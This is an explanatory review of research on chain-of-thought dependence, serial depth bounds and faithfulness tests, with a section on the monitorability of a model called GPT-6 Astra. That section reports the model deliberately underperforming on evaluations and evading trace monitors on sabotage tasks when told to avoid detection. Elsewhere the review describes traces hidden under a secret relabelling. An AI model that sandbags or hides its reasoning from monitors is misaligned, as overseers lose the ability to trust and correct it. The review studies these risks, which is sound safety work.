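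gap = accuracy with the trace − accuracy with the replacement ≥ accuracy with the trace − ceiling

A model with accuracy 1 on long lists from A5 must therefore lose at least 1 − 1/60, or about 0.983, of accuracy when its trace is erased. A model with accuracy 0.75 must lose at least 0.733. On Z60, where the ceiling is 1, the guaranteed loss is zero. A model that never learned to add without writing may still lose all its accuracy there, but another model could keep its full accuracy. On A5, no training can produce a fixed-depth model that keeps its accuracy on ever longer lists without a trace.

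**Depth** concerns a replacement that resembles the real thing. Suppose a shallow computation reads the question and writes imitation traces. Its imitation error η is the average total variation distance between its traces and the model's, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Because the imitator reads only the question, substituting its traces is an erasing intervention, so the resulting accuracy is at or below the ceiling. But the substitution can change accuracy by at most η. It follows that

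accuracy with the trace − ceiling ≤ η

For a model with 0.9 accuracy on A5, η is at least 0.883. A pipeline can write a constant-length trace exactly, so such a trace cannot raise accuracy above the ceiling. A successful model's trace must contain steps that build on one another, and the number of these steps must grow with the input. A developer can safely shorten the trace by removing text that a shallow computation could restore from the rest, such as repeated results.

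The theorem does not determine how fast the trace has to grow. He and colleagues conjecture that A5 needs a trace at least roughly n/log n long. For parity, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the length must grow in proportion to n, but only for transformers whose attention heads each read a single position.

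**Locality** holds because the model answers in one forward pass after the trace ends. That pass is shallow, so some shallow circuit can compute the answer from the question and the finished trace at least as accurately as the model does. For instance, if the trace lists the running products of permutations, the last pass only has to copy the final product.

The same argument applies to a trace that an experimenter has cut or shuffled. If accuracy stays high, the answer was still readable from what was left, but if accuracy falls, the information may still be there. He and colleagues show this with two hand-built transformers that write the same trace, which consists of the n running products followed by 2n + 1 copies of the last one. The first model answers with the most frequent symbol in the trace. The second checks that the trace is in the expected order and gives a fixed answer if it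 isn't. After a shuffle, the first model's accuracy stays at 1.000, while the second's drops to between 0.015 and 0.018. Only a replacement that erases the information guarantees a loss that comes from the task itself.

### Small transformers on group problems

He and colleagues trained transformers of 2, 4 and 8 layers from scratch on lists of up to 256 elements and tested each on 10,000 new lists. Models that learned to write every running product reached an accuracy of 1.000 on A5 at each length from 8 to 128. When the researchers replaced these models' traces with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the guessing rate of 0.0167.

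Erasing the trace also reduced accuracy to guessing on the controls Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 1. On parity, models with a trace scored 1.000 and fell to about 0.5 when it was erased, yet 15 of 18 models trained to answer without a trace scored at least 0.997. Accuracy on A5 would fall the same way if its ceiling were 1, so the experiment is consistent with the theorem but cannot confirm that the task is serial.

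Models trained without traces give more evidence of what a single pass can do. They were trained on the correct running product at every position in the list, but could not write any of these products down. At length 128, they solved Z60 completely. On A4 × Z5, their accuracy was about 1/4, because they learned the part of the product that can be found by counting and guessed among the four remaining candidates. A shallow circuit for the whole product exists, but training did not find it. On S5, some training runs learned to track whether the product was even or odd and reached an accuracy of about 1/60, while others stayed at about 1/120.

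On A5, deeper models could get further into a list without a trace. He and colleagues measured how far a model's running products stayed at least 90 per cent accurate. This distance levelled off at about 8 elements for 2 layers, 30 for 4 layers and 110 for 8 layers. The 8-layer model must therefore combine several elements at once, as the tree method does, rather than do one composition per layer.

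A further experiment trained 4-layer models to write only every k-th running product. They did no better than guessing unless they wrote every product. He and colleagues take this as support for the claim that useful traces must grow with the input, but a trace with every second product also grows with the input. Each step in that trace combines the previous product with two new elements, which is well within what 4-layer models managed in one pass. The failure therefore probably comes from training, not from a limit on what the models can compute.

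The models still depended on their traces after reinforcement learning. He and colleagues gave 4-layer models some training on example traces for lists of 32, then rewarded only correct final answers, using three standard algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and PPO. Final accuracy was 0.709 to 0.804 with the traces and 0.014 to 0.019 with the traces erased. An earlier experiment started with models that were already perfect, so every answer earned the same reward and the algorithms left the models unchanged.

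### Reasoning models on the same problem in words

To test larger models, He and colleagues described A5 as a puzzle about rotating an object. Each of the 60 elements had the name of an orientation, such as "Upright-North", and the prompt listed where each rotation would take the object from every orientation. Four Qwen3 models, open models from Alibaba with 4 to 32 billion parameters, could write up to 2,048 tokens before naming the final orientation. The researchers ran 200 problems for each task and length, and repeated them with each trace replaced by an equal number of copies of a neutral token. The results for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, are:

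| Task | Ceiling | 4 items: trace / filler | 8 items: trace / filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 1/60 | 0.62 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.01 |
| Z60 | 1 | 0.60 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.01 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1 | 0.65 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.01 |
| Parity | 1 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.44 |
| Counting marked items | 1 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.38 |

He and colleagues had expected erasure to have almost no effect on performance on Z60, A4 × Z5 and counting, but report that they were wrong. The models seem to work through all three groups step by step, without using the shortcuts that two of the groups allow. A shortage of layers probably isn't why they fail on four rotations either, since 2-layer transformers trained for the task could track about eight elements in one pass. The experiment shows that these models need their traces for the puzzle, but not that the puzzle's serial structure is the reason.

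*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tests whether models use the steps they write. Xin had 25 open models track letters in four boxes through up to 24 swaps, writing the full arrangement after each swap. When they didn't write the steps, the models that could do the task were at chance from four swaps on, averaging 0.041 accuracy against a guessing rate of 1/24. Xin then replaced one of the written arrangements with a wrong one. The smallest Qwen3 models carried the error through to their answer in 16 to 18 per cent of cases, and the 14-billion-parameter models did so in 97 to 100 per cent. The gap is partly because small models often make other mistakes, but among capable models the rate still rose with size on problems they had worked correctly before the edit.

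These models clearly use their traces and need them on longer problems. But permutations of four objects have a shallow solution, so the ceiling of Xin's task is 1, and a model with different weights might solve it without writing out its reasoning.

### Erasing, cutting and shuffling traces on mathematics

He and colleagues next used two mathematics benchmarks: MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers. They tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on traces from its R1 reasoning model. After each model wrote its trace, the researchers altered the trace and made the model answer immediately.

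Replacing the trace with filler lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.52 to 0.60. They still scored 0.13 to 0.33, with the largest model scoring highest. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 on the 2024 AIME and by 0.69 on the 2025 AIME. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, found similar figures by asking for short, direct answers instead of erasing traces. On 800 problems from the MATH collection, Qwen-2.5-32B scored 0.319 with direct answers and 0.873 with a trace, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.047 and 0.633. Since the two methods roughly agree, confusion caused by the filler is unlikely to be the only reason accuracy fell.

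When the trace was cut short, accuracy rose as the correct answer appeared in the kept text for more of the problems. With the first 25, 50 or 75 per cent of its trace on the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.600. The correct answer already appeared in the kept text for 0.158, 0.383 and 0.683 of the problems. Some of these appearances are coincidences, where the right number occurs for another reason, but the match suggests that models mostly answered correctly when they could copy the result. It also suggests that on most of these problems the model did not state the answer early and then justify it at length.

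Shuffling the sentences of a trace changed accuracy by at most 0.045. By Locality, the answer was still readable without the order of the sentences, presumably because one of them stated it. The order may still have mattered while the model was working out the answer. Shuffling individual tokens reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy to its level with an empty trace, although the complete answer survived by chance in 33 to 45 per cent of the shuffled traces. He et al. attribute the failure to serial work that one pass cannot do. The drop alone cannot establish this, because a model may fail to read a disordered trace that still contains the answer, as their pair of hand-built transformers shows.

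Some of the accuracy that remains after the reasoning is erased may come from memory. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatically checked rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds the same pattern of contamination in Qwen3-8B. A model can give a remembered answer without written reasoning, so the remaining accuracy does not reliably measure how much mathematics it can do in one pass.

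### Models trained with correct and random rewards

The theorems hold for any training method, and He and colleagues checked this with 22 versions of Qwen3 they had trained with GRPO on other mathematics problems. They rewarded some versions for correct answers, gave others a random reward of 0 or 1, and rewarded one only for the answer's format.

On 19 of the 22, replacing the trace with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.29 to 0.66. For example, Qwen3-8B after 45 steps with the correct reward scored 0.853 with its trace, 0.266 with filler, 0.839 with shuffled sentences and 0.271 with shuffled tokens. The base version of Qwen3-8B, which had previously only been pretrained, scored 0.644, 0.286, 0.616 and 0.280 on the same tests after 300 steps with a random reward. Models can therefore depend on their traces even when the reward did not favor useful ones. The dependence most likely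 comes from earlier training, but He and colleagues do not list scores for the starting models, so the effect of each reward is hard to isolate.

Random rewards can raise Qwen's benchmark scores, but researchers dispute why. *Checking the Checkers* cites a gain of 21.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to memorized problems. Other explanations involve the training algorithm or the strength of the original model. Whatever the cause, a higher score after random rewards is not evidence that the reward taught the model to reason.

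The other three versions had accuracies of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.325, and no intervention changed them. He and colleagues excluded these versions from their main comparison because the forced answers did not depend on the traces, in which the correct answer never appeared. These results are compatible with Necessity, which requires accuracy to fall only for models that score above the ceiling. They also show that training can leave a model with a trace that has no effect on its answer, at least when an experimenter forces that answer.

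### How far the theorems reach

Nobody knows the ceiling for MATH-500 or AIME, meaning the highest accuracy a fixed-depth transformer could reach without written reasoning. Erasing a trace on these benchmarks shows that the model used it, and the large losses show that these models, as trained, needed it, but not that every fixed-depth transformer would. The idea of a ceiling requires a task with inputs of every length. It doesn't fit a fixed set of 500 questions very well, because a circuit could store the 500 answers.

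Judging which complexity class a benchmark belongs to is an uncertain substitute for proof. Kurtulush treated MATH as highly serial and general-knowledge questions as shallow, and traces helped far more on MATH. But when he asked another language model to label individual problems by the kind of computation they required, its agreement with his labels was only 0.293, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

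Even for A5, the bounds apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and He and colleagues do not calculate that length for any real model. Kurtulush did so for a related theorem by Chen and colleagues, which needs no unproven conjecture. For Qwen-2.5-7B, that theorem would first guarantee failure at a prompt length of about 10^(10^34) tokens. The figure does not carry over to He and colleagues' bounds, and the model may actually begin to fail at much shorter lengths. But it shows that a proof about growing inputs can take effect only at lengths far beyond prompts of a few thousand tokens.

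A trace can satisfy all three theorems without being readable or truthful. The proofs also cover a model that passes vectors instead of words from one forward pass to the next. With ordinary tokens, a model could write each running product under a secret relabelling of the 60 elements and surround it with false remarks about its method. Erasing this trace would still lower the model's accuracy by 0.983 on long lists from A5, and a shallow circuit that had the relabelling could still read the answer from it. But a person reading the text would learn neither the products nor how the model had found them.

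## How much unwritten serial computation real models allow

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to calculate how much serial computation a given architecture can do before it writes its next token. Theorems about ever longer inputs don't settle this for a particular model. The paper's measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a system can perform without passing through an intermediate result that people can read. In an ordinary language model, every token ends the chain, so only the operations between one token and the next count.

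### Counting operations instead of layers

Layers are a poor unit because nobody has defined exactly what a layer is. A step that rescales a vector might count as a layer or as part of one, and an attention layer does more work in sequence than a simple matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore return to circuits, but their wires carry numbers instead of bits, all with the same fixed precision. They allow two kinds of gate:

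- an associative operation on two numbers, such as adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one
- a function of one number that consists of analytic pieces (pieces that a power series can describe), such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0

Each gate adds 1 to the depth. Adding n numbers takes a tree of additions with depth log₂ n, rounded up. For a network with S parameters that computes a function f, the depth is

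Depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits C that compute f and have size polynomial in S, of the longest path through C

Because the depth is the minimum over circuits, it depends on what the network computes and not on how a programmer wrote it. The size limit again excludes giant lookup tables. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the depth. All the figures below for real models are such upper bounds.

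A system that writes text runs its network many times, so researchers connect copies of the network into one large circuit and mark some points in it as readable, which in a standard language model are the tokens. They then calculate the depth of the computation between each readable point and the readable points before it. The largest of these depths is the opaque serial depth.

### From a small network to Gemma 3

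Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes depth 2.
2. In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (depth 1), adds the products (depth 2) and applies ReLU (depth 1), for a total of 4.
3. The output multiplies four values by weights (depth 1) and adds them (depth 2), for a total of 3.

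The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

The same count applies to Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest model counted, with 1 billion parameters, has 26 layers. In 22 of these, attention covers only 512 tokens, and each layer adds 169 to the depth. The other four cover the whole text of T tokens, and each adds 151 + 2 log₂ T. Reading in the tokens, a final normalization and the output add another 48. The total is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, so doubling the length of the text adds only 8. At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the depth is 4,490.

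| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program takes seconds, while checking a calculation by hand can take hours. Its bounds are about 28 per cent higher than those calculated by hand because it follows the code literally and misses shortcuts, such as including a constant in a sum instead of adding it afterwards.

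Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small networks. The model uses 11 billion parameters per token and had a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. Much of the difference arises because the model has 28 layers and Gemma has 48, so the result mainly shows that a developer can add parameters without adding depth.

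### Recurrence, latent reasoning and memory

Other architectures allow longer unreadable chains. In the formulas below, L is the number of layers, D the length of the vectors, T the number of tokens and K the number of latent reasoning steps. The last column applies each formula to a hypothetical model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

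| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows with | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) | 1,800 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | about 1.7 million |
| Continuous latent reasoning | LK(log T + log D) | 1.8 million for 1,000 steps |
| Persistent unreadable memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D | |

In a standard transformer, a chain of unwritten serial computation ends after at most L layers. A recurrent network passes a hidden state directly from each token to the next, so the chain can run the whole length of the text.

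In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. Hao and colleagues built such a model, COCONUT, in 2024. Each step adds a whole forward pass to the chain. The calculation assumes that people cannot read the vectors.

A model with an unreadable memory could store vectors from one conversation and continue computing with them in the next. This chain of serial computation would grow with every use, so the model's size would not limit its length.

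A model can run recurrently without being deep in this sense. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives the example of Mamba, which normally passes a hidden state from one token to the next. An equivalent calculation can produce the same result largely in parallel, much as a list of permutations can be composed in a tree, and its depth is only moderately greater than a transformer's.

### Redwood Research's rule for readable text

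Redwood Research published its own version of the measure in 2026. It counts a point in the computation as readable only if the output there is rooted in natural-language pretraining, which involves three conditions:

- The model must have started by learning to imitate material that people can understand, including code and images as well as prose.
- Its possible outputs must be tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few with a fixed purpose, such as a marker for the end of a text.
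- Developers must not convert the tokens into a code for some other kind of data, such as the model's internal vectors.

Redwood rules out COCONUT because its vectors are not tokens, and also rules out models that reason in newly invented tokens with no relation to human language. It excludes any training method that directly adjusts a token's representation to suit the layers that process it next, since this could erase the token's ordinary meaning.

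Redwood's gates are more powerful than Brown-Cohen and colleagues'. Each can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ of them. For a standard transformer, the depth is then roughly

layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. The width is the length of the vectors. For the invented model, the logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width raises it to 5,400, while doubling the number of layers, or running all of them twice, raises it to 10,320. If the same model reasoned for 1,000 latent steps before writing anything, its depth would be 5,160,000.

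For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood calculates a bound of 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490. Part of the difference comes from combining several operations in one gate and doing normalizations in parallel with other work. Figures from the two definitions of depth are therefore not comparable. Redwood suggests that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method to calculate both.

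No open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000 by Redwood's count, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth mostly follows the number of layers, but two models are unusually deep for their layer count:

- *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* repeats a normalization procedure many times. Two runs in each of its 61 layers, each with a depth of 100, add up to 12,200. Each run works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it cannot contain any hidden reasoning. Redwood considers the high figure a flaw in its definition.
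- *Kimi-K3* uses a form of attention that carries a hidden state along the text. Redwood finds its extra depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from additional layers.

As open models have grown, their depth has increased slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active per token. Redwood estimates that if this trend continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will double every three to four years. Looping a model so that each token passes through all its layers twice would double its effective depth immediately.

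### What a depth bound rules out

A depth bound can show that a task needs a trace only if the task requires more depth than the bound allows. For permutations, the bounds are much too loose. One of Redwood's gates can compose two permutations of five objects, so a tree of these gates can compose 32,768 permutations, enough to fill Gemma 3 1B's context at one token each, with a depth of only 15, while the bound for that model is 1,954. A trained model can also do far less in one pass than its depth permits. In He and colleagues' experiments, the much larger Qwen3-32B almost never tracked even four rotations without its trace.

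Researchers disagree about how low a bound on unwritten serial computation must be to provide any assurance. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay from September 2026, describes a criterion from the safety researcher Fabien Roger, under which a model relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through readable words. Roger estimates that a forward pass of GPT-3 involves about 400 serial operations, so the criterion would allow 250 loops. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, consulted specialists in circuit complexity, who so far agree that a bound on depth achieves much only if it is very low. He calls a bound in the hundreds (probably meaning layers) "a fake bound".

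Irving's objection is a strong one against using a depth figure to certify that a model cannot scheme without writing it down. Nobody knows how much depth it takes to plan a deception, and the permutation example shows how much can fit into 15 steps. The objection is weaker against using the measure to compare architectures, because a thousandfold increase in depth greatly expands what a model could compute without writing it down, however much depth deception requires.

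The result also depends heavily on what counts as readable. In one proposed method, the model passes on a weighted mixture of possible tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count these mixtures as readable, since they are made of ordinary tokens and the model's training is unchanged. Redwood would not, because pretraining didn't include such mixtures. After 1,000 of these steps, the invented model has a depth of 5,160 if the mixtures count as readable and 5,160,000 if they don't.

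Even a readable intermediate result may explain little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model, which repeatedly revises a whole passage. If the answer is 8 in one draft and 7 in the next, a reader can see that it changed but not why.

Redwood's measure also ignores how training changes the text. The depth stays the same if reinforcement learning turns a trace into gibberish, or if a developer trains the model to do several written steps in a single pass. Redwood designed it this way so that a company can calculate the depth before training begins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that reinforcement learning has so far shaped traces less than pretraining has, but that much more reinforcement learning could make them unreadable. Their measure, unlike Redwood's, would then have to treat the trace as part of the hidden computation.

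### The decline in monitorability of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI said it was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks.

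Most of this evidence comes from such adversarial tests. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. OpenAI saw no evidence of steganography and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that take less reasoning. A model can do those tasks without a written trace, so it can leave out what a monitor looks for without losing accuracy.

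OpenAI's overview does not explain the decline. Redwood guesses that a deeper architecture contributed significantly, but says the cause is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, not Sol's. Redwood thinks OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. For example, if Sol had two-thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, Astra would be three times as deep as Sol. OpenAI has published neither figure.

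Kahn reports that Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder, but for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". Raschka notes that repeating layers does not suppress a visible trace, though a looped model may need fewer written steps, just as a larger ordinary model may.

Tests that allow no written reasoning show that Astra can do more in its layers than earlier models. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT time horizon*, Astra reached at least 98 per cent accuracy on 10 of 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 had reached that level on 4. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing out its reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved a task half the time, Astra would solve it about 90 per cent of the time. Unlike depth bounds, these results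 measure what the trained model does, but they do not show how much of the effect is due to loops rather than size or training.

Future models may be the greater concern. *How concerned should we be* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who notes that Pachocki's statement would also be consistent with a model whose number of loops is adjustable and currently set low. One looped model, Huginn, can run 64 loops per token after training mostly with fewer. Larger looped models have used only two to four, which suggests that many loops may not be worth the extra compute, although the essay takes this from a summary that a language model wrote.

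In October 2026, three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, including Korbak and Balesni, published an open letter. According to Understanding AI, they urged companies not to reduce monitorability further while relying on it for safety. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns.

Later reports suggest that transparency is still declining, for several reasons. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. Inc. Russia describes an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra that links the loss of transparency to architecture, as well as to greater capability, training methods and efforts to save computation. This second-hand account supports Redwood's guess but gives no estimate of how much architecture contributed. It also mentions earlier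 OpenAI work in which a smaller model with a long trace sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computation.

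## Cutting short and corrupting the reasoning

To test whether a model relied on the particular sentences it wrote, researchers edit its reasoning. They cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately, or they insert an error and check whether it affects the answer. Depth bounds don't show whether the model relied on those sentences, because they only limit how much it could work out without writing.

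### Early answering

Early answering measures how soon a model's answer settles. Lanham and colleagues used it in 2023, before reasoning models existed, on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. They chose eight multiple-choice tasks, from school science to algebra, and proceeded as follows:

1. The model wrote 100 traces for each question, with some randomness in its choice of words. The traces had four sentences on average.
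2. The researchers cut each trace after every sentence. A four-sentence trace gives five versions, with zero to four sentences.
3. They gave the model the question with each version and asked for the single most likely answer.
4. They recorded how often this answer matched the one the model gave after the complete trace.

If the model gives the same answer with an empty trace as with the full one, the reasoning looks post-hoc. If the answers match only when the trace is nearly complete, the later sentences made a difference.

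Plotting the same-answer rate against the share of the trace that remains gives a curve. The *area over the curve* is the space between it and a rate of 1. In an invented example with four sentences, the same-answer rates are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. Straight lines between these points form four trapezoids, each a quarter of the trace wide, with average heights of 0.45, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. Therefore

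area over the curve = 1 − (0.45 + 0.55 + 0.75 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.325

An answer that never changes gives an area of 0. The area cannot in practice reach 1, because even guesses sometimes match the final answer. A model that guessed among five options until it was given the last of four sentences would have match rates of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, and an area of 0.7. For each task, Lanham and colleagues averaged the areas across trace lengths, giving more weight to the more common lengths.

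| Task | Area, early answering | Area, added mistakes | Accuracy without a trace (%) | Accuracy with a trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
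| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On AQuA, writing a trace changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time, and a trace cut off before its last two sentences rarely led to the same answer as the full trace. On the three science tasks, writing a trace changed fewer than 10 per cent of answers.

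On LogiQA, the area over the curve is the second largest, but the trace raises accuracy by only 1 point. The trace must therefore be correcting some answers and spoiling almost as many. For example, if it corrected 12 answers in 100 and spoiled 11, accuracy would rise from 42 to 43 per cent. On HellaSwag, the trace lowers accuracy by almost 5 points. The area over the curve measures only whether the trace affects the answer, so we have to look at the difference in accuracy to judge whether the model needs the trace.

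Models rarely receive an argument that stops halfway and is followed by an answer, so cutting a trace short may also change the answer because the input is unfamiliar rather than because reasoning is missing. The test would then overstate how much the answer depends on the trace. On ARC Easy, the model gave nearly the same answers wherever the researchers cut the trace, so stopping early does not disrupt its answers to easy questions. It might still do so on harder questions, where the model is less confident in its initial answer.

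### Adding mistakes

Lanham and colleagues also had a second model rewrite one sentence of a trace to introduce an error. The original model then continued from that sentence and gave an answer.

In one AQuA question, 30 per cent of people own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four, so the correct share with at least four is 7.2 per cent. The planted mistake changed 24 to 20, and the model then calculated 6 per cent. Since 6 was not one of the options, the model chose 4.67 per cent, although 7.2 was slightly closer.

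The tasks ranked in nearly the same order on this test as on early answering, but the area was larger on every task, by 0.05 to 0.11. Part of the increase may not come from the mistakes. The model chose its words partly at random, so it might have reached a different answer even if it had continued from the original sentence. But up to a fifth of the rewritten sentences may not have contained a plausible mistake, which would make the effect look smaller.

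### Model size and addition

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues measured only how often writing a full trace changed the model's answer. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than any other size tested on six. Smaller models gained little or no accuracy from writing a trace, probably because they could not reason well enough to benefit. Dependence on the trace thus rose with size as models became able to use it, then fell as the questions became easy for them.

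In Xin's later experiment with swapped boxes, larger models followed their written steps more closely. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because even the largest models failed the task without writing out steps, so it was never easy enough for them to ignore them.

In another experiment, models added 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. Larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without a trace, and models of any given size were more likely to do so on easier sums. Because the sums vary in difficulty but not in subject, this result is cleaner than a comparison between algebra and school science. However, it does not show that the models needed serial computation, because a shallow circuit can add a long list of numbers all at once.

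### When reasoning models settle on an answer

Reasoning models often write hundreds or thousands of tokens, much more than the four sentences typical in 2023. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied early answering to four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at two levels of reasoning effort. After each sentence, they inserted the marker that ends the trace, followed by the opening words of an answer, and let the model complete the answer. They found the last point at which the answer changed.

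| Task | Traces in which the answer never changed | Share of text after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% | 35–47% |
| Mathematics with numerical answers | 8–31% | 25–51% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 16–65% |
| Choosing a software tool | 87–99% | 24–53% |

Each range spans the different models. The last column apparently leaves out traces in which the answer never changed. In those traces, all the text comes after the answer has settled, so including them would raise the figures for choosing a tool to at least 87 per cent.

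The paper's headline result is for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged over the tasks, its answer changed on only 32 per cent of questions, and it wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. Tasks differed widely, with the answer changing at least once in 81 per cent of the mathematics traces but in only 2 per cent of those about choosing a tool. On three harder benchmarks, including the 2026 AIME, models wrote on average between 32 and 67 per cent of their text after the last change.

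This later text may still be useful. A model may use it to check a provisional answer, which stays the same if the check succeeds. It is clear only in hindsight that the answer had settled. Single forced answers are also noisy. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B's answer changed about nine times per trace, and many of the changes reversed within three sentences. When Datta and colleagues counted only answers that persisted for several sentences, the average fell below two changes per trace.

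They trained a small classifier on Qwen3-4B's internal vectors to predict whether the model's current answer would be its final one, to see how much of the text it could skip. Stopping when the classifier gave this a high probability saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2 per cent. On mathematics, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about 4 per cent. Much of the late text was therefore unnecessary, but the classifier sometimes stopped the model before it would have corrected its answer.

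### Scoring individual steps

Early answering finds a point after which the answer stays the same, but a trace can contain decorative steps well before that point. The True-Thinking Score of Zhao and colleagues estimates how much each step contributes. It combines two versions of their test, one with the earlier steps intact and one with the numbers in those steps altered. Writing P for the model's confidence in its eventual answer when it must answer immediately after the step, the score is

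½ × ( |P(step intact) − P(step altered)| with the earlier steps intact + |P(step intact) − P(step altered)| with the earlier steps altered )

The second comparison matters for redundant steps. Suppose a model calculates a result and then checks it. If the researchers alter only the check, confidence falls from 0.97 to 0.95, because the original calculation still supports the answer. If they alter the calculation too, confidence is 0.60 with the check intact and 0.10 with it altered. The check's score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.26. A test that altered only the check would have measured 0.02 and made the check look decorative.

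Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60 per cent of steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this measure, as were about 35 per cent from the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent from Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a smaller model's AIME traces, only 6.4 per cent of steps scored above 0.3. In one trace, the model finds that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches, writes "Wait", recalculates with more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of the check scored below 0.005.

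The score can also be low for a step that the model needs. When the model multiplies 4,738 by 6,295, changing the partial product 947,600 to 957,600 would change the final answer if the model continued. But the test makes the model answer right after that step, without the remaining partial products. Its confidence in 29,825,710 would probably be close to zero with either number, so the score would be too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal paths, and they find that later steps tend to score higher. A low score is therefore better evidence that a step is decorative near the end of a trace than near the beginning.

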